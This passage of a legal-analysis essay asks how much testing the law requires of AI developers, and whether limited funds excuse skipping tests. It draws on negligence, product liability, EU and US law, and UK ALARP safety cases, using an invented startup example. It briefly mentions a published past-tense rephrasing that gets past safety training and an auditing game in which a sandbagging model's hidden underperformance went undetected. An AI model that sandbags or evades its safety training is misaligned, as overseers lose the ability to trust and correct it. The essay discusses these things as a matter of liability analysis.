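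These arguments help the startup less than they first appear to. George and Elaine are people, while a startup is a company whose losses fall on its investors, many of whom are rich or have spread their money over dozens of firms. The people its model injures may be much poorer than those investors. Keren-Paz's method compares the two sides, so it could require more of the startup than the Hand formula does. It could also require the $10 billion company to run the $8 million campaign, since Elaine has to buy the cleaner coal even though it costs more than the harm it prevents. The argument would work best for an unpaid hobbyist whose model damaged a rich company's property.

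The public also has an interest in letting small developers compete. If only large companies can afford to release models, customers may have less choice, and fewer independent researchers may be able to check the large companies' claims. This argument is perhaps strongest for the university lab, which gives its model away and can't recover the cost of testing from anybody.

### Replies to the case for counting means

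The people exposed to a model face the same risk whoever built it, so a lower standard for poor developers would help them enter the market by making victims bear the losses, perhaps without knowing it. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that governments can redistribute income more efficiently through taxes than through legal rules. By the same reasoning, if the public wants more small developers, it can subsidise their testing without lowering the standard of care, much as Congress did with its loans.

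A uniform standard can help small firms. When Congress was debating the workplace-safety law, a Senate report quoted by the Supreme Court said that many employers, particularly smaller ones, could not invest in safety and survive competitively "unless all are compelled to do so". A careful startup has the same problem if a rival can save $2 million by skipping the test and then cite lack of money as a defence. Taking a developer's means into account would also give companies a reason to keep their risky projects in subsidiaries with very little money.

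A developer who cannot afford the test does not have to release the model. This is usually the right reply to the defence, but withholding the model also deprives the public of its benefits. Suppose the startup's model would bring the public $12 million of benefit and, without the test, $10 million of expected harm. The table shows the net result of each choice.

| Choice | Benefit | Expected harm | Cost of test | Net benefit |
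|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, then release | $12 million | $5 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| Release without testing | $12 million | $10 million | None | $2 million |
| Do not release | None | None | None | None |

Testing is the best option, but if the developer has no way to pay for the test, releasing the model without it does more good on balance than never releasing it. This is probably the best argument for accepting a lack of resources as a justification. It holds only if the benefit exceeds the full $10 million of expected harm and the developer has looked for money, partners and safer ways to release the model. The startup needs only another $500,000 and will struggle to show that nobody would provide it for a model worth so much. The university lab may find this easier to show, since its model benefits the public without bringing in money to repay a lender.

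Even this argument, like the Hand formula, is open to the objection that the people who benefit may not be the people who are harmed.

### The dispute over feasibility as a principle

Some scholars think feasibility is a better basis for safety rules than weighing costs against benefits. Gregory Keating argues in *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification* (2003) that when an activity puts people at significant risk of death or serious injury, those who conduct it should reduce the risk as far as they can without crippling the activity. Like other critics of the Hand formula, he denies that small savings to many customers can make up for the loss of a life.

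David Driesen made a related argument about who bears the burden, in *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection* (2005). An industry can usually spread the cost of safety over many customers, so each pays little, whereas the people whom a hazard kills or disables lose a great deal. But if a rule closes factories, the workers who lose their jobs also bear a heavy burden. For Driesen, this is why a regulator should require as much protection as is feasible and no more.

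Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner attacked this approach in *Against Feasibility Analysis* (2010). They argued that an industry's ability to survive a rule is a poor guide to whether the rule does more good than harm. A rich industry may have to spend vast sums to remove small risks, while a dangerous industry with thin profits may escape rules that would be well worth their cost. They accepted that unemployment is a real harm, but saw no reason to ignore it until factories close and then treat it as decisive.

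The invented case shows why their objection is strong. Each $2 million campaign halves the remaining expected harm, so a tenth campaign would prevent less than $10,000 of it. The $10 billion company could pay for all ten with 0.2% of a year's revenue, so if it had to do everything it could afford, it would have to run the tenth too.

Keating can answer that the principle applies only to significant risks. After nine campaigns, the chance that the fault remains is about 1 in 50,000, and a regulator could reasonably call that insignificant. But then the outcome depends mostly on where the regulator draws that line, and little on the company's wealth.

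Masur and Posner also object that feasibility lets poor industries off too lightly, and this is harder to answer for AI. Driesen defends leniency on the grounds that closing an established industry would seriously harm its workers. Delaying a new model until someone has tested it rarely does comparable harm. Feasibility may therefore be a good reason to require more than the Hand formula does from rich developers whose models could kill people, but it is a poor reason to require less from a startup.

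### Means and the size of a fine

A defendant's wealth is more clearly relevant to sentencing. In England and Wales, the Sentencing Council publishes a guideline for fining organisations that break health and safety law. The court first assesses culpability and harm, without considering the organisation's means. An organisation is highly culpable if, for example, it left out measures that its industry recognises as standard or ignored its employees' concerns.

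The court then chooses a starting point based on annual turnover. For high culpability and the most serious category of harm, this is £2.4 million for a large organisation, £950,000 for a medium one, £250,000 for a small one and £160,000 for a "micro" one. Two developers that made the same mistake would therefore be equally guilty, but the largest could face a starting fine 15 times that of the smallest. The safety lawyer Rob Elvin described the same division in an article that predates the current guideline: an organisation's size has no bearing on its guilt, but the court should consider its means when setting the fine. (He also thought it arguable that small firms could justify taking fewer precautions, though British safety regulators refuse to consider whether a particular firm can afford one.)

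A developer with little money can still receive a large fine. The court normally adds any money the organisation saved by breaking the law, because "it should not be cheaper to offend than to take the appropriate precautions". Paying both the £160,000 starting fine and the $2 million saved on testing would bankrupt the startup. The court could let the startup pay in instalments or reduce the fine to protect its staff and customers, but in some bad cases the court may accept that the fine will put the offender out of business. Cutting costs at the expense of safety is also an aggravating factor, so a developer that says it skipped a test to save money may be fined more.

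An organisation that wants a court to consider its finances is expected to provide three years of accounts. If it does not, the court may infer that it can pay any fine.

### A company with high revenue and large losses

A developer's means can be hard to determine, as OpenAI's finances show. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) that the company had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If means were measured by profit, OpenAI would rank below a university lab that breaks even.

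That conclusion would be strange, because on these figures OpenAI spent about $20.9 billion in the quarter, or $227 million a day. The $2 million campaign would equal about 13 minutes of its spending, and the $8 million one about 51 minutes. Lord Justice Megaw's test was whether the defendant could find the money, and a company whose backers let it spend twice what it earns can clearly find enough for tests of this size. Its losses result largely from decisions about how much to spend and how fast to grow, and a private company, unlike a council in New South Wales, cannot put such decisions beyond challenge.

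A very large testing programme is a harder case. Suppose one cost $1 billion a quarter, increasing the loss by about 9%. If it prevented $3 billion of expected harm, omitting it would be negligent under the Hand formula, and the losses would be no defence. If it prevented only $200 million, the formula would not require it. A court or regulator that favoured feasibility might still require it, and would then have to decide how much an industry can afford when one of its leading companies has yet to make a profit. In the cotton case, the Supreme Court left open whether a standard that threatens an industry's long-term profitability can be feasible.

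In sentencing, a court may fine OpenAI above the usual range because its revenue would put it among the largest organisations. OpenAI's lawyers could point to the company's losses, since a low profit margin can be a reason to reduce a fine. The court would also have to consider the company's finances as a whole, including its ability to raise money.

OpenAI could more convincingly claim that it lacked the money for testing if investors stopped covering its losses. It might then be unable to keep testing models that millions of people already used. It could still restrict or withdraw a model at little direct cost to itself, although this would hurt people who had come to depend on that model.

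## Product liability: faults that were undiscoverable and faults that were only expensive to find

A negligence claim is about what the developer did, including whether it should have paid for a test. In a product liability claim, the claimant instead tries to show that the released model was *defective* and that the defect injured her. Under the strictest rules, she does not have to show that anyone was careless.

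This makes it harder to use a lack of money as a defence, because a model's faults are the same whether a startup or a $10 billion company releases it. But the cost of testing can still matter if a court considers it when deciding whether the model was defective, or if the developer argues that nobody could have discovered the defect.

### The American test for a defective design

American law recognises defects in manufacturing, in design and in warnings. *Product Liability II*, a collection of cases from legalguide.ie, reproduces definitions from the Restatement (Third) of Torts. A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the product's intended design, and the seller is liable for it even after taking all possible care. A product has a *design defect* if the seller could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a "reasonable alternative design", and the product is not reasonably safe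 without it.

A fault in an AI model is usually a design defect, since every copy of the model has it. A claimant might prefer to call it a manufacturing defect instead, on the grounds that no engineer intended it and that it may even contradict the developer's published rules for the model. If a court agreed, the developer could not defend itself by pointing to the cost of testing. But the claimant's argument would probably fail, because the developer released the model it meant to release.

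Courts commonly decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against its usefulness and against the costs and drawbacks of an alternative design. In the invented case, the alternative is the repaired model, and the repair is free. A court that compares only those two models would judge the faulty one defective whether the testing campaign costs $2 million or $8 million, because the comparison leaves out the cost of finding the fault.

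Some courts have come close to this by assuming that the manufacturer knew about the danger. In *Phillips v. Kimwood Machine* (1974), the Oregon Supreme Court asked whether a reasonable manufacturer would have sold a sanding machine if it had known of the risk. A reasonable developer that knew its model had a $1 billion fault, and could fix it for nothing, would not release the model with that fault.

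The cost of testing does matter under the Restatement, because it limits design defects to foreseeable risks. Its commentary treats sellers as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, and an $8 million testing campaign that prevents only $5 million of expected harm is hard to call reasonable. The result is much the same as under the Hand formula. The startup's lack of funds still makes no difference, because the standard is what testing was reasonable for such a product.

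In California, a claimant can also prove that a design is defective by showing that the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect (*Barker v. Lull Engineering*, 1978). The cost of testing is irrelevant under this standard, but courts reserve the standard for products that jurors can judge from everyday experience. It might be better suited to a chatbot that encourages a child to hurt himself than to a subtle fault in a model that writes security software. If the claimant instead relies on the balance of the design's risks and benefits, *Barker* requires the manufacturer to prove that the benefits were greater.

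### What a manufacturer has to know

A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by remaining ignorant of its product's dangers. Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation for 33 years and developed asbestosis and mesothelioma. A federal appeals court held the manufacturers strictly liable. According to ELR's summary of *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973), they had neither tested their products for harmful effects nor used knowledge about asbestos that had been public for over 30 years.

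In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation*, Judge Wisdom (1973) wrote that a manufacturer must have the knowledge and skill of an expert. It must keep up with scientific discoveries, test its product, and do research in proportion to the danger.

Much of this work costs little. Once researchers have published the finding that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense can get past a model's safety training, any developer can try it in an afternoon. Under *Borel*, missing the paper would not excuse a startup. The duty to do more expensive research depends on how dangerous the model is, so the startup and the $10 billion company would have the same duty if they released the same model.

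In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), another asbestos case, the manufacturers pleaded the *state-of-the-art defence*, arguing that even people at the forefront of science could not have known that asbestos was dangerous in the concentrations their products gave off. The California Supreme Court allowed evidence of this kind in failure-to-warn claims, because a manufacturer can only warn of risks that someone could have known about.

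### Why failure to test is seldom a separate claim

Although manufacturers have a duty to test, many American courts do not let a claimant sue over a missing test alone. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1999), a California appeal court upheld judgment for the manufacturer on a claim of negligent testing, because a failure to test cannot injure anyone by itself. Bexis (2007), a lawyer who blogs from the defence side, explains that the omission does harm only when combined with an actual event, such as the sale of a badly designed product. Bexis also quotes a Pennsylvania ruling that treats any duty to test as part of the claims over design and warnings.

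This rule usually makes little difference to the claimant. Nobody has a reason to sue over an untested model that turns out to be safe, and someone injured by an untested model can sue over its design and use the missing test as evidence. *Avoiding product liability claims*, a legal article, reports that the vast majority of courts have held manufacturers liable when the court could point to another test that would have exposed the defect. It adds that it is unclear whether the claimant must prove such a test existed.

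The rule can work against a claimant who has good evidence of poor testing but cannot say what was wrong with the product. This may be a common problem with AI models, since even their developers often cannot explain the models' behaviour. But the rule doesn't help a developer that says it could not afford a test, because the claim is about the model rather than the testing.

### The European development-risk defence

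*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires member states to make manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Only individuals can claim compensation, which covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or property used only for work, so part of the $1 billion of harm in the invented case might fall outside it.

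A manufacturer can escape liability under the *development-risk defence* by proving that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

The European Union's 1985 directive on product liability had almost the same defence, and the leading interpretation is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The British version of the defence asked what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The European Commission complained that this turned strict liability into negligence. The court dismissed the complaint, since nothing showed that British judges would misapply the defence, but it explained what the defence means:

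- The relevant knowledge is the most advanced that exists, and not just what the producer's own industry uses.
- The law presumes that the producer had this knowledge, whatever it actually knew.
- The knowledge must have been accessible when the product went on the market.

The court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, gave an example of inaccessible knowledge: a researcher in Manchuria publishes a discovery only in a local Chinese-language journal. He thought a European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to know of it.

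The startup's finances are irrelevant because it would have to prove that nobody could have found the fault with the knowledge then accessible. Its position would be better if the only test that could reveal the fault were a rival's trade secret. An English judge has suggested that unpublished research kept within a company's laboratory might be the modern equivalent of the Manchurian journal. Once the rival publishes the method, other developers lose this argument, even if they lack the computing power to use the method.

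A developer that did little testing may also struggle to prove the defence, because it has few records to show what testing could have found. The claimant's task is easier than in negligence. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the model was defective if the developer refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect is likely, and the European Union gives machine learning as an example. She also doesn't have to prove that the $2 million campaign would have found the fault, so the campaign's 50% success rate doesn't protect the developer as it does in negligence.

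The directive makes few concessions to small developers. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which would probably protect the university lab because it is not trading, regardless of its resources. A company that builds the lab's model into its own product is liable for the model's defects. If the startup is small enough, it can agree with a business customer that the customer will not reclaim from it any compensation paid because of the startup's software, but injured people can still sue the startup.

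### Known risks that no test could detect

The development-risk defence is less clear when people know that a fault may exist but cannot tell whether a particular product has it. The Queen's Bench Division faced this problem in *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), a claim by 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions in England and Wales. Specialists had known since the 1970s that some donated blood, perhaps 1% to 3%, carried the infection. The blood authorities did not screen for it until September 1991 and argued that the public could not expect the impossible.

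Mr Justice Burton ruled for the claimants. Doctors had not told the public about the risk, so patients were entitled to expect clean blood. He held that it was irrelevant whether the authorities could have avoided the infections, or how costly or difficult that would have been. He thought asking which tests were too expensive would bring back the inquiry into negligence that the 1985 directive was meant to remove.

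The development-risk defence failed too. In Burton's view, it covers only unknown risks, and a producer that knows of a risk but keeps supplying the product is liable even if it cannot identify the defective items. The authorities had also pointed out that they had a duty to supply blood and could not withdraw it from the market. Since this did not protect them from liability, a startup that chose to release its model would have little hope of relying on the defence.

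Burton accepted that people might have to put up with a risk that was fully known and socially acceptable. Developers often warn users that chatbots make mistakes, and they might argue that the public has accepted that risk. But under the new directive a warning is not enough to make a defective product safe, and people injured by a model they never used have not accepted the risk.

The judgment describes similar cases from other European courts. Germany's Federal Supreme Court held a company liable when a mineral water bottle exploded because of a hairline crack that seven inspections had missed. In 1999, a court in Amsterdam was more lenient in the case of a patient who had caught HIV from donated blood. The donor had been infected too recently for the screening test to detect the virus, a risk that the blood foundation put at one in a million. The court found the blood defective but accepted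 the development-risk defence.

English judges have since moved away from part of Burton's approach. Crown Office Chambers' *Wilkes v DePuy International Limited* (2016) reports that, in a case about an artificial hip, the court held that avoidability, cost and the balance of risks and benefits can all help determine how safe people may expect a product to be. Mrs Justice Andrews agreed in *Gee v DePuy* (2018), although the law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that the court also warned against letting ideas of negligence into the assessment.

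These rulings would help a developer that skipped the $8 million campaign because it was poor value. They are less useful to a startup that skipped the $2 million one, since they are about cost, not what a particular producer can afford. They also concern British law, and the new directive does not apply in Britain. *Relevance of Risk-benefit for Assessing Defectiveness of a Product*, a comparison of thirteen European legal systems by Santos Silva, Fairgrieve and colleagues, describes a long-running debate over whether risks and benefits belong in the test at all.

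### Where AI faults fall

How these rules apply to an AI model depends on how hard its fault was to find. The table covers cases where the fault made the model defective under European law, so the developer needs the defence.

| Type of fault | American claim under the Restatement | European development-risk defence |
|---|---|---|
| An existing test would have shown it at modest cost | The law treats the developer as knowing about it | Fails |
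| Only an extremely large sample would have shown it | Depends on whether so much testing was reasonable | Probably fails |
| It was a known type, but no method could detect it in this model | Depends on whether a safer design or a warning was available | Fails on Burton's view, but might succeed on the Amsterdam court's |
| Nobody knew that such a fault could exist | Usually fails, because the risk was not foreseeable | Succeeds, unless the country has excluded the defence |

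A harmful answer that appears once in 100 short runs is clearly a discoverable fault, because a few hundred dollars of testing would probably reveal it. The developer therefore has no good defence in either system.

A failure that occurs once in a million runs is a harder case. Ruling it out could cost from $5.5 million to $1.4 billion, depending on the task. An American court could decide that no reasonable manufacturer would spend $1.4 billion on such testing. Under the European directive, the developer would have to argue that the fault was undiscoverable even though it knew how to look for it, by running the same test more times. Its best argument would be that knowledge does not "allow" a discovery if nobody could pay for the test. A national court might accept that in an extreme case, but the directive does not mention expense, and the argument would not work for a $5.5 million test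 that large companies can easily afford.

A fault can also become easier to discover over time, as some rare failures did when Angell and colleagues published their sampling method. In Europe, the development-risk defence also depends on knowledge that becomes available while the manufacturer still controls the product, and a developer keeps control as long as it can update the model. A company that runs its model on its own servers could therefore have the defence at release and lose it a year later, when somebody publishes a better test.

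A known type of fault can be undetectable in a particular model. The auditors in the sandbagging game knew what to look for and still could not reliably find it. On Burton's reasoning, a sandbagging model is like an infected bag of blood. Because the developer knows of the risk, it bears the loss if the risk materialises, however good its tests were.

A very broad description of the known risk would harm developers most. If a fault counts as "known" simply because everybody knows that AI models sometimes behave in ways nobody predicted, the defence will never be available for AI. The directive's introductory notes give this view some support, because they state that a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm it causes.

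But the same reasoning would abolish the defence for medicines, since everybody knows that a new drug may have unknown side effects. Burton himself thought the defence was meant to avoid discouraging innovation. The blood authorities knew which disease was involved, how it spread and roughly how often, which is much more than knowing that something might go wrong. A sensible court would probably require knowledge of a reasonably specific type of fault, such as sandbagging, but not of the exact prompt that triggers it.

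### Whether American law treats AI as a product

These American rules on defects apply only if the model is a product. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the Restatement's definition of a product as "tangible personal property", which doesn't obviously include software that people use over the internet. The Restatement also covers other things that people distribute and use in a similar way, so courts have some room to decide.

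*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known AI case on this point. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes how Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, formed an intense attachment to a chatbot and died by suicide in February 2024. Her claims included negligence and product liability. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations.

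This distinction would matter for claims about testing. A missing safeguard is clearly a defect in the app, but a developer could argue that dangerous advice is an idea. The claimant might reply that the design made the advice likely. Conway's ruling does not settle the issue, because it only allowed the claims to go forward and does not bind other courts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. The Raines' suit against OpenAI also pleads strict product liability, so a California court may consider the same question.

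Legislators could settle it instead. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027. AI Frontiers describes a Rhode Island bill, in committee in June 2025, that would go further than a design-defect test. It would make developers liable for injuries to non-users if the AI's conduct would have been negligent or intentional in a human, even if the developer had taken considerable care.

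Commentators disagree about whether new laws are needed. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that long-standing general law can deal with AI, and that laws written for one technology become outdated quickly and favour established companies. AI Frontiers questions whether judges have the technical knowledge to set good standards and calls for Congress to act. The cost of testing is a difficult issue for judges, because those who apply the Restatement have to decide how much testing is reasonable, and AI developers themselves disagree about that.

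### When the European rules take effect

The new European directive removes most of the doubt about whether AI is a product, because it covers AI systems whether people install them or use them online. Information, however, is not a product. In a 2021 case, the European Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper defective. The advice told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer would have a weak argument if it compared its chatbot to the newspaper, because the newspaper only carried a columnist's advice, whereas the chatbot's own software produces the answer.

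The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) Models already on sale remain under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. A substantial update after that date can count as a new product, so a developer that keeps improving an old model may soon come under the new rules.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

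Each country also has to decide whether to keep the development-risk defence. Luxembourg and Finland had excluded it, according to Burton's judgment, and the new directive lets countries keep such exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December. A country can also introduce a new exclusion for a specific category of products if this is proportionate and in the public interest, so it could make developers liable even for AI faults that nobody could have discovered.

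## Safety cases: the developer must show that further testing is grossly disproportionate

Negligence and product liability claims begin after somebody has suffered harm. In some dangerous industries, a company must instead persuade a regulator in advance with a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear operators' licences require one, and British law has similar requirements for offshore oil and gas platforms and large chemical plants.

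A safety-case regime reverses the burden of proof. In negligence, an injured person has to show that a missing test was worth running and would probably have found the fault. With a safety case, the developer has to show that it has done enough, even if nobody has been injured. This removes the difficulty over causation, because nobody has to prove that a missing test would have prevented a particular injury.

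### The test from a mining accident

British safety law requires employers to reduce many risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard specialists usually call *ALARP* ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Its accepted meaning comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Coal Board argued that shoring up every roadway in its mines would cost too much, and the Court of Appeal ruled against it.

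Lord Justice Asquith wrote that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, "whether in money, time or trouble", needed to avert it. The owner can omit a safety measure only by showing a *gross disproportion* between the two, meaning that the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The owner must also make this calculation before the accident, a requirement Bampton (2025) quotes in a talk on ALARP. A developer that never considered a test before release is therefore badly placed to argue afterwards that the test would have taken too many resources.

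The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace-safety regulator, tells its staff in *ALARP "at a glance"* to presume that the employer will take a safety measure. As extreme examples, it says that spending £1 million would obviously be grossly disproportionate to save five workers from bruised knees, but obviously not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

In *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, an October 2025 guide for its inspectors, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reduces the test to two questions: what more could the operator do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it do it? The startup could easily name the $2 million campaign in answer to the first question, and would answer the second by saying that it has only $1.5 million.

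### Whether the operator can afford the measure

Neither regulator would accept that answer. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which explains how the agency makes decisions, states that an employer's ability to afford a measure is "not a legitimate factor" in assessing costs. HSE wanted employers to compete on equal terms. It was describing how it chooses new rules, but ONR takes the same approach to individual operators and holds them all to one standard, whatever their size or resources.

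ONR makes a small allowance for operators with limited means. It accepts that having the means to carry out a measure, and deciding which measures to carry out first, can sometimes count as part of the "time" or "trouble" involved. If the startup's only two security engineers were already repairing a more dangerous fault, it could reasonably ask to finish that work before starting the campaign, but this would not entitle it to release the model before the campaign was done.

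A shortage of money also has a different effect under a safety case regime than in a lawsuit. A startup that loses a negligence case may be unable to pay the victims, who then bear most of the loss. If a regulator rejects the startup's safety case, the model is not released, so there are no victims to compensate.

### What counts as a cost

Whether a developer can afford a precaution is irrelevant, but the precaution's cost matters a great deal, so developers have a reason to exaggerate it. HSE counts only the costs necessary and sufficient to reduce the risk, and leaves out the extra expense of a "deluxe" measure where a standard one would do. In Kapoor and colleagues' web-browsing test, a far cheaper set-up gave nearly the same accuracy as an elaborate one. A developer in that position could not count the price of the elaborate set-up.

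Operators also have to subtract any savings. Suppose the fault in the invented case would cause $100 million of damage to the developer's own systems as well as harming other people. The campaign would prevent $500,000 of that damage on average, so the net cost of the $8 million campaign would be $7.5 million. (HSE does not subtract the value of a better reputation or lower insurance premiums.)

The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft HSE summary copied by the pipeline industry group UKOPA, gives more detailed rules. If a safety measure only postpones production, the operator can count the interest on the delayed income as a cost, but not the income itself, because oil left in the ground while engineers work on a platform can still be sold later. If testing postponed $4 million of profit by a month, the cost at 6% annual interest would be $20,000.

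An AI developer could object that, unlike with oil, a month's delay can lose a month's sales for good, because a better model may replace its model on the same date however late it is released. ONR allows operators to count lost profit, so the developer might be able to add the full $4 million. But it would first have to show that it could not have avoided the delay by running the tests alongside other work, since under the checklist operators should consider planned downtime.

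The checklist counts only costs that fall on the operator. A developer could not include the benefits users would miss while waiting for the model, although a court might consider those benefits in a negligence case. ONR also leaves national concerns such as "keeping the lights on" out of its decisions, because it has no authority to judge them. The regime can therefore block a release that would do more good than harm, and the release of the startup's untested model might be one.

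### How much more than the benefit

According to HSE, the courts have never given authoritative guidance on what counts as gross disproportion, and HSE has no formula for it. Its inspectors use rules of thumb from the 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. For risks to workers, the operator may leave out a measure only if it costs more than three times its benefit. For risks to the public, the threshold is about twice the benefit when the risk is low and ten times when it is high.

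In the invented case, the campaign prevents $5 million of expected harm. The developer would therefore have to pay up to $10 million for it if the risk to the public were low, and up to $50 million if the risk were high. The campaign costs $8 million, which is below both limits, so ALARP requires it even though the Hand formula does not. If the developer could also count $4 million of lost profit, the total would be $12 million, which is above the limit for a low risk but below the limit for a high one.

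The factor also affects how many campaigns the developer has to run, since each one prevents half as much harm as the one before.

| Standard | Campaigns required at $2 million each | Campaigns required at $8 million each |
|---|---|---|
| Hand formula | 2 | 0 |
| ALARP, factor of 2 | 3 | 1 |
| ALARP, factor of 10 | 5 | 3 |

A regulator might not insist on all five campaigns, because the factor should fall as testing reduces the risk.

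### How a small probability shrinks the duty

Multiplying the benefit by 10 sounds strict, but it may not require much if the operator estimates a very low probability. The UKOPA checklist has an example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. The checklist values each death at £1.25 million, each major injury at £140,000 and each minor injury at £11,000, so the benefit of removing the risk completely is:

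- Deaths: 20 × £1,250,000 × 0.00001 × 25 = £6,250
- Major injuries: 40 × £140,000 × 0.00001 × 25 = £1,400
- Minor injuries: 200 × £11,000 × 0.00001 × 25 = £550

The total is £8,200. HSE thought a factor of more than 10 unlikely, so the company might have to spend up to about £82,000. On these figures, the company could refuse to spend £100,000 on a measure that was certain to prevent an explosion causing £32.8 million of harm.

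The result depends almost entirely on the estimate of 1 in 100,000. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the limit would be £820,000. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance for major-hazard sites that HSE has since withdrawn, warned that estimates of how often accidents happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

An AI developer could reduce its duty in the same way. If it estimated the chance of the fault at 0.1% instead of 1%, the campaign would prevent only $500,000 of expected harm, and the limits would fall to $1 million and $5 million. It could then refuse the $8 million campaign and, at the lower factor, the $2 million one too. Engineers can base some estimates on the failure records of individual components, but a new model has no such record. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300,000 independent clean runs to show that a failure occurs less than once in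 100,000 runs.

HSE has some protection against optimistic estimates because it expects operators to vary their assumptions and see whether the conclusion changes. Under its checklist, if an input could be wrong by a factor of three, a cost less than three times the limit is not a compelling reason to refuse a measure. Suppose the developer puts the chance of the fault at 0.3%, but that estimate could be wrong by a factor of three. With a disproportion factor of 2, the limit is $3 million, and the $8 million campaign costs 2.7 times as much. The developer would therefore have to justify its estimate much better before it could leave the campaign out.

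When the likelihood of an event is extremely uncertain, HSE may assume that it will happen and look only at its consequences. On that assumption, the first campaign would prevent $500 million of harm, and $8 million would clearly not be disproportionate. The duty would still have a limit, because even with a factor of 10, the developer would have to run 12 of the $2 million campaigns, for $24 million, but could refuse a thirteenth. This calculation assumes that the campaigns are independent, but repeating the same kind of test would soon stop finding anything new.

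### Relevant good practice

Instead of making these calculations, most employers follow *relevant good practice*, meaning established measures that a regulator accepts as normally sufficient for a given hazard. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) treats these measures as a minimum. An employer can use different measures if it shows that they control the risk at least as well, but it cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify doing less.

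Good practice can come from official codes, regulators' guidance, technical standards or established industry practice. ONR distinguishes it from *best* practice, which is more than the law requires. HSE warns its staff that a strict precaution does not become compulsory just because a few companies have adopted it. So Anthropic's use of interpretability audits would not oblige other developers to run them, at least until a regulator had assessed the method and recognised it as good practice.

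If a regulator recognised the $2 million campaign as good practice, the startup could no longer argue that the fault was too unlikely to justify the expense. Its best option would be to offer an equally effective but cheaper measure, such as releasing the model to only half the intended users.

Good practice gives less guidance on new technology. HSE tells employers to follow whatever good practice exists and then consider what else they could do. When an accident could harm many people, HSE may also give sound engineering more weight than arguments about the probability of failure. AI developers already have some obvious candidates for good practice, such as trying published methods of getting past a model's safety training. But they have no agreed set of tests that would normally be sufficient for a frontier model, so they could not satisfy an ALARP duty just by completing a standard list.

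### Risks that no cost can justify

Some risks are too high for an operator to defend by pointing to the cost of reducing them. HSE classes risks as broadly acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. As a guideline, it sets the upper limit of broadly acceptable risk at a 1 in a million chance of death per year. Risks become unacceptable at about 1 in 1,000 per year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. HSE would normally rule out an activity with an unacceptable risk, whatever the activity's benefits, unless the operator could make it safer or there were exceptional reasons to keep it.

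Suppose the $1 billion of harm in the invented case is the deaths of 100 particular people, whom the fault would kill within a year of release. Each of them has a 1% chance of dying, which is 100 times the limit for the public of 1 in 10,000. The developer would have to run seven campaigns to bring the risk below that limit, which would cost $14 million at the lower price. The cost test requires fewer campaigns, even with a factor of 10.

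If the victims could be any 100 of the model's 100 million users, each user's chance of dying is only 1 in 100 million, well within the broadly acceptable region. But HSE has a separate guideline for accidents that kill many people at once. Under this guideline, the risk from a major industrial site is intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A 1% chance of 100 deaths is 50 times that limit, and the developer would need six campaigns to get below it. HSE designed the guideline for places like chemical works and cautions that it may not suit other kinds of risk, so a regulator would have to decide whether software that fails in many places at once is similar enough.

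ONR treats whether a risk is acceptable as a separate question from whether it is ALARP. An operator may have done everything reasonably practicable and still be running an unacceptable risk. The startup could therefore prove that every further test would be grossly disproportionate and still not be allowed to release its model.

American nuclear law has a similar division. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court struck down a rule that would have let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission consider costs when deciding what safety improvements to require at existing plants. The court held that the commission must ensure adequate protection of the public regardless of cost, and may consider cost only when requiring safety measures beyond that level. It did not define adequate protection in numbers, so the commission still has to judge what level of protection is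 adequate.

### Whether the disproportion has to be gross

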